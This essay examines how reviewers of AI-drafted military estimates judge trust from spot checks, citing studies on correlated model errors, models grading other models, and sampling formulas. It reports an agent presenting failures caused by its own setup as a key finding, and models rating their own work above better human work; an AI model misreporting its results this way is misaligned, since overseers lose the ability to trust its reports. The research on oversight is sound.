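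In one example, the program predicted that a model's correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change anyone's view of whether the model could answer a complex chemistry question. A wrong answer would be more likely to change their view. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people see little significance in a success on an easy question, but warn that this interpretation doesn't hold for every pair of questions.

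These results are evidence against a simple version of carry-over, in which any correct detail makes people trust everything else. Seeing that a model knew about a television sitcom did not make people expect it to be good at arithmetic. A reviewer might confirm a supply company's name without trusting the forecast any more. But the claims in the river estimate all concern the same brigade and come from the same document, so reviewers may see them as more closely related than sitcom knowledge and arithmetic.

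Vafa and colleagues also tested whether people's expectations would lead them to use models in the right places. They scored each prediction using a weight that increases with the harm a mistake would do. If someone gives a model a 90 percent chance of being right, the prediction scores 0.9 if the model is right and 0.1 times the weight if it is wrong. A weight of 1 suits a person who will use the model when it is more likely right than wrong, and a weight of 99 suits a person who needs to be 99 percent sure.

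The researchers rescaled the scores to run from zero to one and compared eight models. GPT-4 ranked first at a weight of 1, with a score of 0.569, but last at a weight of 99, where its 0.379 put it behind much smaller models such as Alpaca (0.392). GPT-4 could answer more questions, but its successes led people to expect too much of it on other questions.

The models in this comparison are now outdated. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is also small, and the expectations came from the program that imitated people, not from people who had used GPT-4. The result is best read as showing that a better model can be riskier to rely on when its remaining errors fall where users don't expect them. This would matter in high-stakes uses, such as an estimate that decides where a division sends its only reserve.

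### Easy successes, hard successes and silly mistakes

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT they tested, from August 2023, got 82 percent right. It failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

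Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Participants who predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person expected about 85 and 30 percent.

In the next part, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, learned how it had done on another problem, and estimated again. In the researchers' regressions, a success on a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about five points more than a failure on a hard one.

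Dreyfuss and Raux define an easy problem as one that most people can solve, while an easy claim in an estimate is one that a reviewer can check quickly. Their result therefore may not mean that 32 easy successes would do little to impress a reviewer. Few officers could recite the load limits of a dozen bridges, though any of them could look the figures up. A reviewer who confirms all 12 may feel that the drafter has done something difficult, and success at difficult problems raised expectations most.

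Another experiment showed that people can choose badly between a person and an AI even after plenty of experience. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people each decide 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI. The AI solved 66 percent of both easy and hard problems. People solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, so the best choice was to give the AI only the hard ones. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before making the next, then settled on a final policy.

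For half of the participants, the researchers gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them. In this group, 34 percent gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent of those who saw a neutral "black box". The success rates were the same, so the more human presentation alone seems to have made people more likely to assume that an AI better at one task was also better at the other. Many chatbots have a name and a conversational style, and a headquarters could easily remove some of this from its own tools.

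The same researchers also studied mistakes by a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable they seemed. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a reasonable mistake, while advice on baby food is a silly one. Silly mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance 80 percent more than reasonable ones. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39 percent of those who had seen silly mistakes and 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable ones.

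A draft that gets a town's name wrong could mislead a reviewer in a similar way. The reviewer might reject a sound estimate because of a bizarre slip, but would accept an unsound estimate in a draft without any slips.

### Why people expect abilities to go together

The inferences in these experiments make sense when the one being judged is a person. Someone who can solve hard algebra problems can nearly always do simple sums. School tests rely on this pattern when they use a few dozen answers to estimate a pupil's ability in a whole subject.

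A made-up example shows how strongly it can affect a reviewer. Suppose half of all staff officers are able and half are not. Able officers get 99 percent of easy questions and 80 percent of hard ones right, while the others get 90 percent of easy questions and 30 percent of hard ones right.

| What the reviewer has seen | Chance that the officer is able |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One easy question right | 52% |
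| One hard question right | 73% |
| One hard question wrong | 22% |
| One easy question wrong | 9% |
| 32 easy questions right and none wrong | 95% |

One easy success barely changes the chance that this officer will get a hard question right, much as the participants' reactions suggest, but 32 in a row raise it from 55 to 78 percent.

The reasoning assumes that a single ability produces both the easy and the hard answers, and that each easy answer is separate evidence of that ability. Neither assumption is safe with a language model, which might copy all 32 facts from one reliable database and then have to infer the enemy's intent without such a source.

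People seem slow to drop the assumption that an AI has a single level of ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They were particularly poor at learning an agent's separate strengths and weaknesses, which a reviewer would need to know to decide which parts of a draft to trust.

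*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a related habit with a later model, GPT-4o. People predicted the choices it would make on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment tested preferences rather than right answers, so it doesn't repeat the work on mathematics problems, but in both cases people used themselves or other people as a guide to what the model would do.

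### Models that failed at easy questions

Whether the human pattern misleads depends on how models behave. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science and reworking text. For most questions, the researchers measured difficulty by a simple feature, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carries in a sum. They then used a separate study of people's expectations to convert each measure into an expected failure rate for an average person.

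All the models did worse as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to where they would fail. But no model family was dependable enough on easy questions for users to stop checking them. No LLaMA model got 60 percent correct on the simplest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues write that a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail to add 3,913 and 92.

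This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, in which how hard a problem was for people did not predict ChatGPT's results at all. The difference may come from the tasks, since Zhou and colleagues' additions ran up to 100 digits, while the school problems covered a much narrower range. In both studies, the models sometimes failed where a competent person would not.

The newer models in the study also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead. In the study's tests of human supervision, people frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. But supervision can work when reviewers have something to check against. People in the news-article experiment caught about three-quarters of the errors when they had the full text. Wout Schellaert's conclusion that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution", given in AlphaGalileo's press release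 about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, therefore goes too far as a general rule.

A current model would solve nearly all of these sums and school problems. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from slightly later systems, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these were anecdotes and those systems are also old. Newer models may still fail unexpectedly, but on other tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in research, still warns that success on one task may not extend to related ones. In its example, a model can define a metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise one in a text. Similarly, a model writing an estimate could give the correct doctrinal definition of readiness and misjudge both battalions.

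The findings about people may last longer than the findings about models, because they concern habits people learned from dealing with each other. But Vafa and colleagues note that these habits may change as people come to understand language models better. An officer who has used a language model every day for two years might generalise quite differently from a crowd worker in 2023.

### Testing carry-over directly

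None of these experiments shows how a staff officer would treat the river estimate. Most participants were members of the public or academics, and the researchers already knew the answers to the questions in the accuracy experiments. No participant checked the easy claims in a real military estimate and then rated its judgments. The auditors who rated evidence more favourably after reading about a client's accurate past estimates came closer to doing this, but they did not check the claims themselves.

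A direct test would need three groups of officers and a draft in which all 32 easy claims were correct. The first group would check those claims and then rate the eight judgments. The second, a comparison group, would spend the same time on unrelated paperwork before rating the judgments. The third would do the same paperwork, then read a note saying that a colleague had confirmed the 32 claims before rating the judgments.

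If the officers who checked the claims rated the judgments higher than the comparison group did, that would be evidence of carry-over. Higher ratings from the officers who read the note would suggest that carry-over can spread to people who have checked nothing, such as a commander who sees only that a draft has passed review. The researchers should also plant a flaw in one of the judgments and record who notices it. For example, they could add an annex of fuel deliveries that contradicts the claim that two battalions are not ready. Without the flaw, the experiment might show that checking raises confidence but not whether it makes reviewers miss errors.

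The number of officers needed would depend on the size of the effect. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of 63 officers would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The same chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 250 officers in each group, which may be more than most headquarters could spare.

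## Where errors fall in AI-drafted analysis

Error clustering is the tendency of errors to occur together instead of at random. It affects how much reviewers can learn about a draft's judgments from finding no errors in its details. In an AI draft, errors may be concentrated in one kind of claim, such as forecasts, or a single false premise may cause errors throughout the document. Different models may also make the same mistake, so a model used to check another's draft may miss its errors.

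### Well-defined and open-ended work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on the work its own staff do. In October 2026 it published results for six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much background information as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

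Epoch scored the models' work against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

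Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for employees, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graders marked the work by hand, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, yet the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so this gap suggests that success on checkable questions may not predict the quality of other work.

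In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason not to ask a model whether its own estimate is sound.

Each score covers a whole task, so there are no separate error rates for easy and hard claims. On a hypothetical rubric with 12 easy requirements and eight hard ones, a draft that meets all 12 easy requirements and one hard one scores 65 percent, and so does a draft that meets eight easy ones and five hard ones. A commander should much prefer the second draft's judgments, though its details need more correction. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models' points came partly from easier items, but they published no breakdown in that summary. One organisation supplied all the tasks and graded them by its own standards.

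Training may contribute to such a gap, because developers who train a model on evaluators' approval reward the qualities evaluators can check.

### The Air Force's DASH-2 trial

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force held a trial in Las Vegas called DASH-2, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that recommends a weapon system for a given target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, doesn't specify whether any team used language models.

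Henley reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Its accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the trials, told reporters that the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He described the mistakes as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

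The two accounts are compatible, because people also produce plans that don't work. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the next trial, DASH-3, only 48 percent of the human plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 percent for the best AI system. This is strong evidence that software can do well at a task that takes judgment, though it is less clear how the typical system did.

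| Trial | Time taken by AI | Time taken by people | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, official account | Less than 10 seconds | Not given | AI on par with people |
| DASH-2, the general's account | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | Some AI plans not fully viable |
| DASH-3, official account | Less than a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best AI, 48% for people |

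The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes a general's example of a flawed plan, which assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target on a cloudy day. A reviewer could confirm that the weapon is in stock, that the aircraft can carry it, that the target gives off heat and that the aircraft can reach it in time. All four claims could be true and the plan could still fail, because thick cloud can hide the target's heat from the sensor.

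Checking a plan's parts separately can't find conflicts between them. A plan with ten elements has 45 pairs that might conflict, and 120 groups of three. Nobody has time to test them all. An experienced weapons officer knows which few combinations tend to conflict, but a reviewer who can only look up ranges and coordinates probably doesn't.

The number of options adds to the reviewer's work. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and even at 90 percent, 600 would be. At one minute per solution, a reviewer would need 100 hours to go through all 6,000.

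Neither official account explains who decided whether a plan was valid, or by what standard. In a simulation, experienced planners can judge whether a weapon suits its target and whether the aircraft have enough fuel, but they can't learn how a real enemy would have reacted. The simulations in the 2025 trials also didn't fully include weather, so staff added some of its effects by hand, such as closing an airfield. The software that chose the infrared weapon may therefore never have received a cloud forecast. If so, a reviewer who compared its plan with its input data would have found nothing wrong.

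### Five errors from one false premise

In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer could confirm the 22 percent by counting the failed runs, but the finding would still be wrong because the failures came from the setup.

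In an estimate, a mistaken premise can affect many judgments at once. Suppose the river estimate correctly reports that drones have seen no fuel trucks on the road to the enemy brigade for two days. From this, the model infers that the brigade has received no fuel. In reality, trains have been bringing fuel to the rail town at night, and the brigade plans to cross the river tomorrow. The draft goes on to make five claims:

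1. The brigade has one day's fuel left, because it had 108,000 litres two days ago and its 90 tanks use 36,000 litres a day.
2. Two of its three battalions are not ready for a night crossing, because they are saving fuel.
3. The enemy commander means to hold the east bank, since the brigade could not keep up an attack.
4. If the division moves its reserve to the river, the enemy will answer with artillery and stay where it is.
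5. A crossing within 72 hours is unlikely.

All five conclusions are wrong, even though the drone report is accurate and the subtraction is correct. A reviewer who looked for contradictions would find none, because every conclusion follows from the same mistake. The reviewer might even take the agreement between the second and third claims as extra support for both.

This clustering also helps the reviewer. One photograph of tank cars at the rail town would cast doubt on all five claims, whereas five unrelated errors would take five separate checks to find. Noticing that the draft depends on the premise is difficult, though, especially if the model never stated the premise and wrote only that the brigade was short of fuel.

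It would help if models reliably questioned the information they received. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read workplace messages in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and each model then produced its own estimate. Some versions of the messages contained an impossible statistic. In one scenario, an analyst estimated customer retention from a sample of 2,400 and claimed a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size should give an interval more than three points wide.

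When shown that claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the problem at least 95 percent of the time. When the claim was one of four, the five models with readable reasoning questioned it less than 30 percent of the time, and even then they usually relied on the analyst. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because only the first task asked for a review. Asking for a review also made the models criticise every valid claim, so a reviewer who relied on such requests would face many false alarms.

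Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate moved from the other sources' average towards the analyst's figure, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same with impossible statistics (0.67) as with valid ones (0.68).

The researchers then gave the models a checklist that named the exact statistical tests to run. They conclude that it made the models more suspicious in general instead of better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones. That conclusion seems slightly too harsh. With the checklist, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell to 0.28 for impossible statistics but only to 0.50 for valid ones. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Other models did worse, however. A staff officer could also write such a checklist only by knowing in advance what might be wrong.

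The experiment did not use the newest models or anything resembling a military report, but the result suggests that a model that can spot a bad figure won't necessarily do so while drafting. The training methods Pradhan and Goley examined reinforced the models' reliance on rigorous-looking presentation without teaching them to verify the numbers.

### Using a second model as a checker

A headquarters short of reviewers might ask a second model to check the first model's draft for mistakes. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as reviewers of scientific papers. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers and left evidence in each paper that contradicted the planted errors. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors, and 22.2 percent when instructed to cross-check the paper's claims.

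The two models had different strengths. Without the extra instruction or figures, Pixtral-Large found 36 percent of the numbers that contradicted a result elsewhere in the paper, while Qwen found 1 percent. Neither found any of the claims that reversed a trend, such as a statement that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. So a second model can catch errors that the first would miss, but both can miss the same error.

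Stronger models would presumably find more of these planted contradictions, but they may also be more likely to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

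Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and other similarities. Some of the overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer could fool people too. The researchers did not measure whether two human experts would have agreed less often on the wrong answers.

Researchers tested what happens when one model grades another. The grader treated its own answers as correct, so it approved wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers that didn't. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A headquarters that used a weaker model to check a stronger one could get a list of objections to correct judgments.

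Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined how newer models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

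Suppose one model drafts 1,000 yes-or-no judgments, a second model checks them, and each is wrong on 80. If their errors were independent, the checker would repeat about six of the drafter's errors and could flag the other 74. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would repeat about 48 and could flag only 32. The second model would still be worth using, but its approval would be much weaker evidence than its 92 percent accuracy suggests.

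The true overlap might be smaller than Hossain and colleagues found. When three strong models disagree with the answer key, sometimes the key is wrong, and the study would then count three shared errors where there were none. The researchers found that random mistakes in the key made little difference to their main group of judges, but those judges were much weaker models that made many more errors of their own.

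Adding more models helps only up to a point. The researchers created the main group of ten judges by giving five small models two kinds of prompt each. Using a formula that allows for shared errors, they estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Combining weak and strong models provided more independent information than using strong models alone, but a majority vote of 11 mixed models was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three strong models from different companies.

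Changing the type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers could not determine why, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the overlap.

In the river estimate, a second model given the same drone report and nothing about the railway would probably also conclude that the brigade is short of fuel. It might do so even if its errors on other questions were unrelated to the first model's. Giving it the railway photographs would help more than choosing a model from a different company.

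### Better models and cleaner drafts

Hard claims may not always be as unreliable as they are now. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, including architecture and video animation, to a professional standard. The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These projects require many choices that no simple test can grade, so AI is also improving at work that is hard to check.

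Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found progress on tasks that are hard to score, although most of their tasks involve software. They warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. This could leave reviewers with better drafts but less idea of where the remaining errors are.

Accuracy on easy work is some evidence of a model's ability on hard work. In Epoch's October tests, the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the leading models did better. A reviewer could therefore use easy questions to tell a poor model from a good one. But reviewers in one headquarters may receive all their drafts from the same model, so they need to know which of its drafts to trust. Comparing easy and hard errors within individual drafts from one model would answer that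 question, but none of these studies did so.

Better tools could make a clean check of the easy claims less informative about a draft's judgments. A model that can search the engineers' bridge register and do its sums in a program should get more of the easy claims right, whether or not its judgment of the enemy commander is sound. In an invented example, half of all drafts have sound judgments. Without tools, 60 percent of the sound drafts and 20 percent of the unsound ones have no errors in their easy claims, so a draft that passes the check has a 75 percent chance of being sound. With tools, the figures are 98 and 94 percent, and the chance falls to 51 percent.

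| What the reviewer finds | Chance of sound judgments without tools | Chance of sound judgments with tools |
|---|---|---|
| No easy errors | 75% | 51% |
| At least one easy error | 33% | 25% |

When the model has tools, a clean check barely changes the 50 percent chance the reviewer started with, even though the drafts contain far fewer errors. The reviewer finds errors less often but learns more from each one. If a model with access to the register still gets a bridge's load limit wrong, the reviewer should find out whether the search failed or the model ignored the result, because the same fault may have affected the model's judgments.

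## What a clean spot check proves

Reviewers of AI drafts will often find no errors in a spot check, and this should become more common as models improve. How much a clean check should reassure them depends on how they chose the claims, how many they checked and how likely they were to recognise a false one. With a few assumptions, they can quantify this.

### Two false claims among 40

Suppose two of the 40 claims in the river estimate are false. A reviewer picks ten claims at random, checks them properly and finds nothing wrong. This happens whenever both false claims are among the 30 that the reviewer did not pick:

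Chance of missing both = 30/40 × 29/39 = 0.56

The bad-pass probability is the chance that a document containing errors passes a partial check. Here it is 0.56, so the flawed draft passes more often than it fails.

That figure is the same wherever the false claims are, as long as the reviewer picks at random from all 40. If the reviewer starts with the easy claims instead, and both false claims are among the eight hard ones, checking all 32 easy claims will find neither.

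Suppose a proper check takes five minutes for an easy claim and 80 minutes for a hard one. Checking all 32 easy claims then takes 160 minutes, enough to check two hard claims instead. If both errors are among the eight hard claims, checking two of those at random misses both errors with probability 6/8 × 5/7 = 0.54. Checking ten claims picked at random from the whole draft works about as well, because those ten include two hard claims on average, and only the hard claims contain errors.

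| What the reviewer checks | Time | Chance of missing both if errors fall anywhere | Chance of missing both if they are among the hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of all 40 claims, at random | About 200 minutes | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| All 32 easy claims | 160 minutes | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 of the 8 hard claims, at random | 160 minutes | 0.90 | 0.54 |

A reviewer has good reason to check the easy claims if errors are equally likely anywhere in the draft. In that case, a reviewer who spends 160 minutes on easy claims finds at least one error 96 percent of the time. The argument for checking hard claims depends on errors being more common in them. Epoch's tests suggest that models do worse on open-ended work, but they didn't measure errors in easy and hard claims within the same draft.

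These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim, which is fair for a load limit but optimistic for a judgment. A reviewer might spend 80 minutes on the two battalions' readiness and come away persuaded by a mistaken argument. If the reviewer recognises a false judgment only half the time, two hard checks miss both errors with probability 0.76:

- The reviewer picks neither false claim with probability 15/28, and misses both.
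- The reviewer picks exactly one with probability 12/28, and fails to recognise it half the time.
- The reviewer picks both with probability 1/28, and fails to recognise either a quarter of the time.

Checking all eight hard claims would take more than ten hours and still miss both errors a quarter of the time.

### How likely a draft that passes is to be right

When a draft passes, a commander wants to know the probability that it is free of errors, which is called the predictive value of a pass. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives formulas for this value and for the bad-pass probability. In these formulas, a draft has n claims, and the reviewer checks b of them at random. A bad draft has f false claims, and p is the probability, before any check, that the draft has none.

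Bad-pass probability = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

Predictive value of a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × bad-pass probability)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If a reviewer checks ten of 40 claims and two of the 40 are wrong, the probability of missing both errors is again 0.56.

If 1,000 drafts contain 40 claims each, and half the drafts have no errors while the other half have two, then all 500 good drafts will pass ten random checks, and so will about 279 of the bad ones. Of the 779 drafts that pass, 500, or 64 percent, have no errors. Ten clean checks therefore raise the commander's confidence that a draft is free of errors from 50 percent to 64 percent, a modest gain.

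The gain shrinks as a draft gets longer. The table applies the formulas to five random checks of drafts with two errors, again starting from even odds.

| Claims in the draft | Share checked | Bad-pass probability | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.53 |

As drafts grow from 10 claims to 80, the share of drafts that pass rises from 61 to 94 percent. A headquarters that judged its AI tool by its pass rate would think the tool was improving, even though each pass was becoming weaker evidence. A language model can easily add true but unimportant claims. If it added 40 correct place names to the river estimate, the predictive value of ten clean random checks would fall from 0.64 to 0.57, although the judgment about the enemy would be no worse.

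Bańka and Chudziak compared their formulas with simulated checks. They built sets of claims from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections that label each claim by whether the evidence supports it. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 good sets and 1,000 bad ones and checked each set 20 times. The results closely matched the formulas, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulation used random selection and treated the labels as a perfect check. The match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how errors are distributed in real AI drafts.

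The same formulas give the number of checks a reviewer needs. If a draft is equally likely to have two errors or none, a predictive value of at least 0.8 requires checking 5 of 10 claims, 20 of 40 or 40 of 80. For 0.9, the reviewer needs to check 7, 27 or 53. The number of checks therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of claims.

The right target depends on the stakes. Under Bańka and Chudziak's rule, a draft is worth accepting if the predictive value is at least L ÷ (V + L), where V is the benefit of accepting a good draft and L is the harm of accepting a bad one. If the harm is four times the benefit, the predictive value must be at least 0.8, and ten clean random checks of the river estimate would not raise it that high.

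A draft's length weakens a spot check less if the number of errors grows in proportion. When a fifth of the claims in a bad draft are false whatever its length, the predictive value of five clean checks falls only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. The difficult case is a long draft that is nearly all correct, the kind better models are likely to produce.

The starting odds matter as much as the check. If 80 percent of drafts are free of errors, ten clean checks of the river estimate raise the chance that this draft is error-free to 88 percent, compared with 31 percent if only 20 percent of drafts are. The formulas treat all errors alike, so misspelling the name of a supply company counts as much as misjudging intent. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that real drafts may contain claims of unequal importance and errors that occur together.

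Reviewers are more likely to break the assumption of random selection than any other. If all the errors are in the hard claims and the reviewer checks only easy ones, the bad-pass probability is 1. The predictive value is then p ÷ (p + 1 − p), which equals p, so the pass gives the commander no reason to trust the analysis more than before.

### Checkers that miss errors

The formulas also assume perfect checks, and real checks fall well short of that. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether the language model Claude Opus 5.5 could tell if numbers in papers written by AI agents were traceable to their sources. The model accepted 19 (36 percent) of 53 claims that human annotators had found untraceable. At that error rate, a checker making ten random checks of the river estimate would miss both false claims 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a perfect checker.

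Combining the language model with a rule-based program helped. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were traceable. But nearly half of the traceable claims failed to get both approvals, so people would still have had plenty to review.

How strictly a reviewer defines an error can change the result even more. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. AI models proposed possible errors in the notes, then other passes decided which were real. One model reviewed a sample of 1,295 proposed errors under two different instructions, with the same evidence each time. It confirmed 9.3 percent under a strict instruction to reject any proposed error that was defensible, and 79.0 percent under a lenient one.

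In one exercise, a physician upheld 20 of the 21 errors confirmed under the strict standard, but also judged all nine of the rejected ones to be genuine. So a note could look clean under that standard and still contain real mistakes.

Reviewers can usually agree on whether a bridge's load limit is correct, because the register either lists 60 tonnes or it doesn't. They may disagree about a claim such as "The enemy commander means to hold the east bank." One reviewer may pass it because the evidence is consistent with it, while another may reject it because the evidence is just as consistent with an attack. Reviewers should decide before they start whether evidence must only be consistent with a claim or must also support it over the alternatives. Otherwise, "no errors found" will mean little to anyone else.

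### When easy claims justify trust in hard ones

Carrying trust over from easy claims to hard ones is justified when a clean check of the easy claims makes it more likely that the drafter also got the hard ones right. Suppose a headquarters receives equal numbers of careful and careless drafts, which look the same. In careful drafts, 1 percent of easy claims and 10 percent of hard claims are false. In careless drafts, the figures are 20 and 40 percent. Before checking anything, the reviewer should expect 25 percent of a draft's hard claims to be false.

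The reviewer then checks ten easy claims and finds no errors. A careful draft passes this check with probability 0.99^10, or 0.90, and a careless one with probability 0.80^10, or 0.11.

Chance that the draft is careful = 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.11) = 0.89

Expected error rate in hard claims = 0.89 × 10% + 0.11 × 40% = 13%

The reviewer has tested no judgments at all, yet is right to trust them more than before.

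| Clean easy checks | Chance that the draft is careful | Expected error rate in hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 74% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 13% |
| 20 | 99% | 10.4% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 10.0% |

If all 32 checks come back clean, the expected error rate for hard claims falls to 10 percent, and more clean checks would not lower it further. By then the reviewer is almost certain that the draft is careful, but careful drafts still get one judgment in ten wrong. The last 12 checks take an hour and lower the rate by less than half a percentage point. If errors in hard claims occur independently, a careful draft with eight hard claims has a 57 percent chance of getting at least one wrong.

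If errors in hard claims are unrelated to errors in easy ones, the expected error rate for hard claims stays at 25 percent no matter how many easy claims the reviewer checks. The check still lets the reviewer identify drafts with careless details, but the judgments in the other drafts are just as unreliable.

Search tools also weaken the case that accuracy on easy claims carries over to hard ones, as in the earlier example of drafts written with and without search. If tools cut the easy error rate in careless drafts from 20 percent to 2 percent, 32 clean checks would lower the expected error rate in hard claims only from 25 to 23 percent.

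Finding an error also changes the estimate, but how much depends on the number of checks. In the original example, one error in ten easy checks raises the expected hard error rate to 32 percent. One error in 32 easy checks leaves it at about 11 percent, because a careless draft would have had six errors on average in that many checks. A reviewer who rejects a draft at the first mistake may therefore reject a good one.

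To use this reasoning, a headquarters needs to know that drafts with more errors in their easy claims also tend to have more errors in their hard claims, and roughly how many more. It could learn this from past drafts by the same model on similar subjects, once their judgments had been checked by experts or against later events. The percentages above are invented, and a reviewer without such records would have to invent them too. The records aren't needed when a hard claim rests directly on a checked fact. For example, confirming a port's capacity supports a deduction about the port regardless of who drafted it.

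### What auditors may conclude from a sample

Auditors have long had rules about how far they can extend the results of a partial check. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, in effect since 1983, tells auditors to give every item in a population a chance of selection so they can expect the sample to be representative. The international equivalent is ISA 530. Ireland's version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), warns auditors who pick items informally not to avoid those that are difficult to locate. A reviewer who skips judgments because they are hard to test introduces the same kind of bias.

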